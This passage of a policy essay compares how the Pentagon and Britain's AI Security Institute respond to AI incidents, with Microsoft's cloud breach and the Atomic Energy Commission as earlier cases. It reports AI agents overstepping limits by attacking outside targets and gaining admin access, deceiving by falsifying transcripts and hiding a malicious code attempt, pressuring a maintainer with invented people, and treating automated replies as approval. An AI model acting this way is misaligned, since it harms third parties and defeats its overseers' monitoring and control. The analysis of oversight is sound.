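The launch does not fit well with the idea that dependence explains the Pentagon's conduct. OpenAI was already working on the department's classified networks, but GenAI.mil users had Gemini and had not yet built ChatGPT into their work on the platform. Postponing ChatGPT for another month would have disrupted very little, so urgent need does not explain the decision to go ahead. Pressure to add new models quickly may explain it, since Hegseth told officials to do so in his January strategy.

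The government had reacted more forcefully to a different danger in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models after someone found a jailbreak. Spencer Fane points out that other models could replicate that jailbreak, and considers OpenAI's breach in July "qualitatively different" because the models improvised an attack on their own initiative. The June restriction applied to products that customers were using. In July the government had no public access to suspend, even though the breach might seem to warrant a stronger reaction, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack and had already locked away its weights.

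### Compared with the exclusion of Anthropic

In February, orders to stop using Anthropic's products came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum to the company. That dispute was about contract terms, and the first break-in that Anthropic later disclosed happened in April. The summer's incidents, by contrast, led to talks, letters, inquiries and voluntary guidance.

The contrast is less damning than it looks, because excluding a supplier makes sense if others are safer, and four suppliers had reported incidents by late September. In May, the Pentagon had major AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Moving OpenAI's work to Google would have meant moving it to another company whose agents had gone rogue.

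Hegseth also clearly had a decision to make in February, because Anthropic would not agree to a clause that he considered essential. A break-in during a supplier's private test involves no contract or deadline, and it may not be clear which Pentagon office should respond. Large organizations often do nothing in such cases, whether or not they depend on the supplier's product.

A fairer test of the Pentagon's response is whether it took smaller steps than excluding a supplier. It could have retested its agents, reduced what they were allowed to do, or required suppliers to report incidents within a few days, all without losing a supplier. These steps would also have suited the problem better than exclusion, because every developer's agents might have the same fault.

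The government's reasoning in the two cases is still hard to reconcile. In March, Emil Michael justified Anthropic's exclusion partly by warning that its model was a "black box" that might hide dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Anyone worried mainly about black boxes should have found these incidents more alarming than a dispute over contract terms.

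The government could reply that it distrusted Anthropic as a company but not OpenAI. That position is consistent, and Hugging Face's chief executive agreed that OpenAI had shown no malicious intent. But OpenAI's good intentions did not prevent the attack. An agency that judges a model by how much it trusts the supplier will have trouble with failures like this.

### Were the military's systems safer?

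The Pentagon may have had good reason to think its own systems would not behave this way. The internal research model did most of the damage to Hugging Face, and OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards to test its capabilities. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

The military also restricted what its models could reach. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. The model worked in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to weapons. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reported that OpenAI's models would run only on cloud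 networks, away from systems such as autonomous weapons.

This explanation works well for a chatbot on a classified network, because a model that can only answer questions has few ways to break into anything. It works less well for the department's unclassified networks, where staff had created more than 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026. Williams's *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* reports that those agents handled about 25,000 sessions a day. Most of this was routine office work within set boundaries, and most of the agents were probably far less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also set boundaries for its agents, and it learned that they were inadequate only after the agents had crossed them.

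The claim about different models is also only partly true. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as internal-only, reproduced part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. It is unclear whether the Pentagon was using that model.

OpenAI's claim about its safeguards may well be correct for ordinary customers. But the Pentagon would need to know whether the same safeguards were running on its own networks, since a government-specific model such as Claude Gov can have lighter ones.

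METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, because they believed the scorer would read them. An agency that relies on similar records to supervise its agents would have reason to check them against logs the agents cannot change.

Isolation is therefore a reasonable explanation for leaving the classified systems alone, but the department would have to test it. It could do this fairly cheaply by putting a capable agent in a copy of one of its networks and seeing how far the agent gets.

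### Disclosure by the companies

Officials may also have held back because the companies were already dealing with the problem. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on July 21, it promised a technical report within weeks, which it published on August 26. It also delayed some of its largest training runs, tightened the isolation of its test environments and invited outside researchers to investigate. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had noticed, then contacted the affected organizations. Sophos praised this as responsible but thought Anthropic could have been quicker.

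There is a good argument for leniency in such cases. If the Pentagon had canceled OpenAI's contract in July, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to search its 141,006 test runs, and other suppliers would have drawn the same conclusion. Anthropic's treatment in the spring had already given them reason to be careful about what they told the government.

But a government that relies on companies' disclosures can learn only what the companies know, and no sooner than they do. Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department's website. OpenAI didn't learn of the June Australian incident until August. Altman admitted that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it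 would have liked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant it was. They fixed the immediate security problems and let the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a week after the outage.

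This is discouraging for the Pentagon because OpenAI had nearly every advantage an overseer could want. It had trained the models, owned the computers and could read the agents' reasoning. A military security team using the company's product would have much less information to work with.

METR's investigation helped fill the gap, but METR also relied on OpenAI's cooperation. Its team spent six days at the company and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, though METR stated that it had disclosed in the report any removals important to its conclusions.

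METR knew the experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it acknowledged that this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR was not buying a mission capability from OpenAI, so an assessor can feel this pressure without being a customer. A government body that needs a developer's permission to test its models would probably feel it too.

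### What secrecy could hide

The Pentagon may have responded without saying so publicly. It has good reasons not to announce which agents it has restricted on a classified network, since an enemy could use that information. Journalists could not easily learn about a new test or a change in an agent's permissions.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for what happened on GenAI.mil. The department could hardly have withdrawn a chatbot unnoticed from a site with more than a million users, and it announced the arrival of ChatGPT. If it had added safeguards because of the July attack, it could have mentioned them in general terms without helping an adversary, which would have reassured the people about to use the product.

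Some of the most useful steps would not need to be secret. The Pentagon could contractually require developers to report serious incidents, and publicly promise to retest its agents after a supplier reports one, without revealing anything about a military network.

A general reluctance to slow down fits the public evidence at least as well as secrecy does. Before the incidents, Trump was already worried about falling behind China, and Hegseth had decided in January that moving too slowly was the greater risk. The Pentagon's growing use of the products may have reinforced this reluctance, but the response to the incidents cannot show how much.

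### A contractor's personal agent

The Pentagon can also be exposed to an AI system it never bought. On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported that an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to a secure Pentagon system. The agent ran there for about two months, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the report, *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). WIRED relied on unnamed sources.

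Several intelligence agencies used the system, which was on the Pentagon's unclassified, internet-connected network and held controlled unclassified information. The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and create cloud servers. The sources said the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the credential leak as confirmed, but other summaries of the same report are more cautious. There was no sign that anyone had reached a classified system.

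Accenture rejects the allegations, saying that a thorough and independent investigation found them "to be without merit" and that it met its legal and contractual obligations. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) reports that the company did not identify the investigators or say whether it denied that the agent had been connected at all. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of its systems.

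Even if the sources are right, this may not have been a loss of control. The contractor apparently gave the agent broad access on purpose, and sending data to the website may have been part of the setup. It could equally have been a security flaw or carelessness. An investigator would need to know what the contractor asked for, and whether the agent hid anything or got around a restriction.

The allegation counts against the idea that an agency can avoid these risks by not buying a product. The Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic in March. WIRED's sources said only that the incident happened "earlier this year", so it is unclear whether the agent was running before or after the ban. Either way, the ban covered what the department and its contractors were supposed to use, and one person with a password and a subscription could easily get around it.

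The case also gives some support to the view that government purchasing can improve oversight. If the contractor had used a Pentagon-approved product, somebody would have tested the model, and security staff would at least have known that an agent was on the network. The personal account probably had one advantage over Claude Gov, because Anthropic's live safeguards run on its commercial products, but there is no indication that they detected anything here.

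Pentagon contractors generally have 72 hours to report certain cyber incidents. WIRED's sources claimed that Accenture did not initially report this one and that its employees did not treat it as urgent. Nobody has publicly established that the rule applied or that Accenture broke it. Matt Triner, the founder of a Washington consultancy, told WIRED that a company would have to report an incident like the one described, but that contractors can fear losing work if they report one.

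## The British AI Security Institute and its partner companies

Britain also wants AI companies' products and investment, yet its AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly publishes bad news about their models. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has never been part of the Ministry of Defence.

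The AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office is also in charge of AI adoption across the public sector. AISI is therefore separate from the defense buyer, but it has always worked alongside officials whose job is to increase the use of AI.

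### How the institute gets models

AISI tests many models before their release, but no law requires companies to submit them. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle described the government's testing work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies". That month he also changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", though its research still included how AI could undermine human control.

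Developers also let the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models without some of their safeguards, such as cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests.

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. Access had improved by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

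The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by December 2025, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

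### Who signed what

DSIT signed the government's general agreements with the AI developers, while the Ministry of Defence made its own purchases.

| Date | British signatory | Company | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | DSIT | Anthropic | Exploring the use of Claude in public services |
| July 2025 | DSIT | OpenAI | Exploring public-service uses and investment in infrastructure |
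| September 2025 | Ministry of Defence | Google Cloud | A secure cloud, worth about £400 million |
| September 2025 | Ministry of Defence | Palantir | A partnership on military AI, with work worth up to £750 million over five years |
| December 2025 | DSIT | Google DeepMind | AI for science and public services |
| December 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind | Joint safety research |

DSIT's memoranda set out intentions and did not commit the government to buy anything. The one with Anthropic named no definite services, according to a news report reposted as *Department of Science, Industry, and Technology* (2025). The memoranda still gave ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. In April 2026 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment while reducing its "over dependencies" (DSIT, *Britain must secure greater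 control and leverage over AI*).

The defense money went to a cloud provider and a defense integrator. It is unclear how much the Ministry of Defence relies on Claude or ChatGPT, the products of the two companies AISI has criticized most.

### The runs of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It had seven models attack them in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It also gave the agents internet access so they could download tools.

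Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3 percent. These rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

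That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance".

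The agent tried to hide what it had done, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, which comes close to loss of control. But AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the task's scope. The instructions did not tell it to leave outsiders alone. AISI did not monitor the runs live, and stopped them only after its security team noticed unusual traffic. The software developer Simon Willison said the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that the people were real.

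According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI disclosed all this on August 4, a week after discovering it, and another testing organization reported similar cases the same day. AISI named both models and listed its own errors. That was admirably frank, though the incident would have been hard to keep secret, since strangers had seen the malicious code and AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosted the project, to help clean up.

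### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. No outsider could have noticed these attacks, so AISI could have withheld this finding much more easily than the previous one.

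Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This matters to an agency that relies on agents to ask before doing something risky, because a person who clicks through such requests all day may also answer them without much thought.

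AISI had again switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of attack. AISI thought the main weakness of its test was that Astra might have recognized it as a simulation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In one simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the older model, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket.

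Both accounts could be right, because a model may behave better at office work and worse on difficult hacking problems. A buyer has to decide which of these its own use resembles. Drafting emails is closer to OpenAI's test, while a military cyber unit's work is much closer to AISI's. Without AISI's result, that unit would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's more flattering comparison.

AISI also publishes milder results, which makes it harder to dismiss the institute as only raising alarms. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases, though two versions of Claude often refused to help with the research.

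In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats, including that the network had no security staff to respond and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start. This time the models were doing what AISI had asked. The September result is better evidence of the institute's independence, because a developer may not mind much when a government announces that its product is extremely capable.

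### What the findings changed

There is no public sign that any of these findings stopped or delayed a release. AISI published its GPT-6 Astra results on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when the December results came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. The company may have strengthened them partly because of what AISI told it, but neither side has said so.

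No British purchase appears to have changed either. The government instead advised potential targets of AI-assisted attacks. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities in April, ministers wrote an open letter telling company boards to make cybersecurity a priority, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In December the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

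This is sensible advice for a company that fears a break-in, but a department running its own agents needs different advice, such as what to let them access and which logs to check. Neither the letter nor the December warning focused on that department's needs, although AISI's July and September findings are directly relevant to them.

AISI itself made the clearest changes. It began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests, and auditing old evaluations for similar behavior. AISI's *Blog* lists an October update on that work and a study of why Mythos 5 attempted the July attack.

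The partnerships continued. AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate the July incident, and OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the institute kept its access despite the September result.

### Dependence on the companies and on Washington

Access became less certain in September, for a different reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico's reporting in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

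Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The American request, which also covered OpenAI, is a simpler explanation than Anthropic punishing the institute, which one might suspect because an earlier Mythos had carried out nearly all of July's unsanctioned actions. Whatever the reason, AISI had no legal means of getting the model.

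Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented major jumps in capability. That is true, but AISI has the same reason as CAISI not to upset the companies that supply its models, and outsiders cannot tell how many findings, if any, it has softened or dropped. For example, no title or summary on AISI's blog through October 2026 singles out a Google model for criticism. Google may have had less to criticize, or its models may appear unnamed in broader studies, so this is far too little evidence for an accusation, but it shows how hard it would be for a reader to detect favoritism.

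Members of Parliament have raised related concerns. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Byrne (2026), who chairs another committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet.

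Prime Minister Andy Burnham still relied on persuasion at the end of November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's expertise.

### Why Britain publishes more

Separation from the defense buyer can't fully explain AISI's candor, because CAISI is also separate from that buyer and has stopped publishing.

The institute's move to the Cabinet Office supports the same conclusion. Since July it has shared a department with the officials leading AI adoption, and it published the August, September and December findings after the move. But only a few months have passed, and Cabinet Office officials could still come to resent bad news about tools they have spread through the civil service.

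Money and staff probably matter more. AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and it has recruited leaders from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and from the AI companies. It can build its own simulations and does not have to take a developer's word for the results. Former company employees may go easier on old colleagues, but they also know where to look for problems.

Publishing also suits the British government. Burnham wants other countries to sign an AI safety agreement in 2027 and has promoted AISI as a leader in the field. He told lawmakers that the institute believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Worrying test results help him make that case. They are far less welcome to President Trump, who has dismissed the need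 for international guardrails, and most of the companies they embarrass are American.

Britain also had less to lose from the findings than the Pentagon would have. DSIT's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly exploratory, and a bad result did not force anyone to take a working system away from soldiers. It would be a harder test if a model that the Ministry of Defence already used every day had a serious fault, and AISI wanted to publish while the ministry wanted it to wait. No such dispute has become public.

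## Two earlier cases: Microsoft's cloud and the Atomic Energy Commission

In 2023, the US government had to deal with serious faults in a product its officials used every day, after hackers linked to China exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud to read senior officials' email. Fifty years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was both promoting nuclear reactors and judging their safety. Neither case involved AI, but both have a much fuller public record than the Pentagon's AI purchases.

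### The 2023 email intrusion

A cloud email service gives people who sign in a token, a piece of data that proves who they are. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret cryptographic keys, so anyone who steals a key can forge tokens and sign in as somebody else.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft key from 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), this gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". In May and June 2023, the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from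 the State Department alone.

Some of Microsoft's mistakes were mundane. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. It used to replace such keys by hand, stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, and had no alert for aging keys. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know how the hackers had gotten the key.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag odd patterns in a log of mailbox access. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert and called Microsoft on June 16.

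This is a good example of a customer learning something the vendor didn't know. The department had real email traffic and staff who could write their own test for it, but they also needed the log, which Microsoft supplied only with an expensive license called the G5. An agency on a cheaper license couldn't have written the same test. For an agency that runs AI agents, the equivalent of that log would be a record of everything an agent opened or changed.

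### The review board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together federal officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully with the board's review. The Department of Homeland Security published the findings on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

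The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, and found that other cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. It suggested that Microsoft consider putting new features aside until it had substantially improved its security.

The board also criticized how Microsoft explained the incident. In September 2023, the company announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft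 had found the cause could not properly assess their own risk.

One of the board's members was John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, whose department relied heavily on Microsoft. Others came from the National Security Agency and the White House budget office. Heavy dependence on a supplier evidently doesn't stop officials from criticizing it in public. But criticism was easier in this case because everyone knew that the hackers had succeeded, the board bought nothing itself, and Microsoft's rivals could show what better security looked like.

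The Trump administration disbanded the board in January 2025, when it dismissed the members of Homeland Security's advisory committees. Dismissals this broad are unlikely to have been about Microsoft, but they removed the body best placed to check whether the company had followed its recommendations.

### Free upgrades

Agencies had come to depend more on Microsoft partly because of an earlier attack. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product and stole data from several agencies. The following summer, President Biden asked technology companies to help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered agencies the G5's security features free for up to a year, with consultants to install them.

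Eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer told the news organization ProPublica that the company planned to make the upgrades hard to remove, so that agencies would pay once the free period ended. The G5 retailed for nearly 60 percent more than the license many agencies already had. Salespeople also told agencies they could save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the upgrade made "redundant". According to the former salespeople, every defense customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after renewals in 2022 and 2023.

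Microsoft said its "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent request from the administration. It said agencies were free to choose other vendors and had kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Pentagon said it had tested several vendors' products. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for a competitor, so their account of Microsoft's motives calls for some caution. But the former employees, Microsoft and the Pentagon agree that customers kept the product.

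The upgrade may also have improved security, since G5 included the log that the State Department used to detect the Storm-0558 intrusion. An agency that accepted the offer could therefore detect Microsoft's failures more easily, but it could also have more trouble switching to another vendor in response to them.

In May 2024, a month after the board's report severely criticized Microsoft, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained to Sherman that the Pentagon was "doubling down on a failed strategy of increasing its dependence on Microsoft". Sherman had taken part in the board's review. He told ProPublica that his department had shown no favoritism in choosing the upgrade and that "we knew it worked". His defense is compatible with the board's criticism, since a product can have serious faults and still be the best one available, especially once everyone has learned to use it.

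The government mostly kept Microsoft as a supplier and pressed it to improve. Axios' *Microsoft mobilizes to regain government trust* (2024) described the company briefing agencies on its reforms while Google and others competed for its government business. Microsoft said many agencies had asked for advice on adopting a similar security strategy. Biden later issued an executive order that, according to ProPublica, addressed the fallout from the 2021 offer and directed the government to mitigate the risks.

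Microsoft did change some of its practices. It had begun a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, stopped charging extra for some detailed logs, and promised to put security "above all else". Rob Joyce, who represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" to fix old weaknesses (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). A customer that can't easily leave may still get improvements, particularly when someone else has published a detailed list of the problems.

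### Approving a product already in use

The clearest evidence that dependence can change an official decision comes from the security review of Microsoft's GCC High, a version of its cloud for especially sensitive government data. ProPublica used internal documents and interviews to reconstruct the review, which was done by FedRAMP, the government's shared program for vetting cloud services.

The Justice Department reviewed GCC High for itself and adopted it in early 2020. When FedRAMP began its own review that April, it asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data traveling between servers. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams but that Microsoft gave incomplete answers for years. Microsoft said that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had never set a clear standard for the diagrams.

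Two firms that Microsoft had hired to assess the product also had trouble getting enough information, according to a former reviewer. They reportedly told FedRAMP this in private. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams.

At first, the 2023 intrusion made FedRAMP tougher. The hackers had breached a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved, and the White House asked for a briefing. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, came away believing he had support for standing firm. In October, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, he ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted approval.

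Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took the company's side. She had approved GCC High herself and would have had to answer for a serious breach. The department would also have found it expensive and technically difficult to remove. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says this had "absolutely no connection" with GCC High, and that she stands by her evaluation.)

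In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway on December 26, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. According to an internal summary, it did so because refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

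The reviewers, who didn't need GCC High for their own work, saw its problems clearly. But other agencies depended on the product, so FedRAMP felt it could not act on the reviewers' findings. FedRAMP's own rules had helped create this dependence, because agencies could deploy a product during its review, and this review took nearly five years.

The motives of Justice Department officials are harder to judge. They may have overlooked problems because they needed the product or had already vouched for it. They may also have sincerely thought that FedRAMP was being unreasonable and that GCC High was safer than the old government data centers. In 2025 they learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service the department's sensitive cloud systems, despite the department's rule against foreign staff. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about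 foreign engineers before 2020, though its written security plan did not mention them. It has since stopped the practice.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, maintains that agencies are responsible for deciding whether a service is secure enough. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, as agencies adopt cloud-based AI.

### One commission with three duties

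Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to manage nuclear weapons work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC to continue the weapons program, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

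The arrangement made some sense at the time. Until 1954 the government had a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, so most of the people who could judge a reactor worked for the AEC or its laboratories. Officials were also in a hurry. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

AEC officials knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry they were trying to build, and a panel of outside experts reviewed each application. But officials also worried a good deal about being too strict. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby thought the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power before it got started. The following year a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, in Michigan. The AEC granted a construction permit despite its expert panel's reservations.

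### The emergency cooling hearings

A nuclear reactor still produces heat after operators shut it down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can overheat and melt. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the reactor with water before this happens.

In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated such an accident with a small model. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without cooling the core. The model differed from a real power reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that the real systems would fail, but they showed that engineers understood those systems less well than they had thought. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened a public hearing on them in January 1972.

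The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, sent Daniel Ford, then in his twenties, to question the witnesses. Some of the AEC's own specialists and laboratory researchers turned out to doubt the official position. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* opens with Ford's testimony from August 1972, in which he said he was astonished by how many people took a position "quite divergent" from the AEC's.

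So the AEC had people who could see the problem. But the division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, which gave researchers a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The hearing let outsiders question the researchers in public. An agency can have many internal experts and still present a more confident view than they hold.

The hearing lasted until July 1973 and included about six months of sessions. That December, the AEC announced stricter requirements, including a reduction from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident. The AEC tightened its own rules while it was still responsible for promoting the industry, but only after a very public fight. The dispute continued, and in September 1974 a safety specialist in Idaho resigned in protest.

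### The split of 1974

On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and weapons work. Both began operating on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

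The conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them was one of several reasons for the split, which was not simply a direct result of the cooling dispute. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* gives "more efficient management" as its purpose. Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together at a time when the country was worried about its energy supplies.

Separation removed one reason for the regulator to go easy on the industry, but it could not guarantee that the regulator would spot the next problem. The research agency got the national laboratories, so the regulator still relied on that agency for much of the best expertise. In 1979, four years after the new regulator began work, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

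### Dependence and conflicting duties

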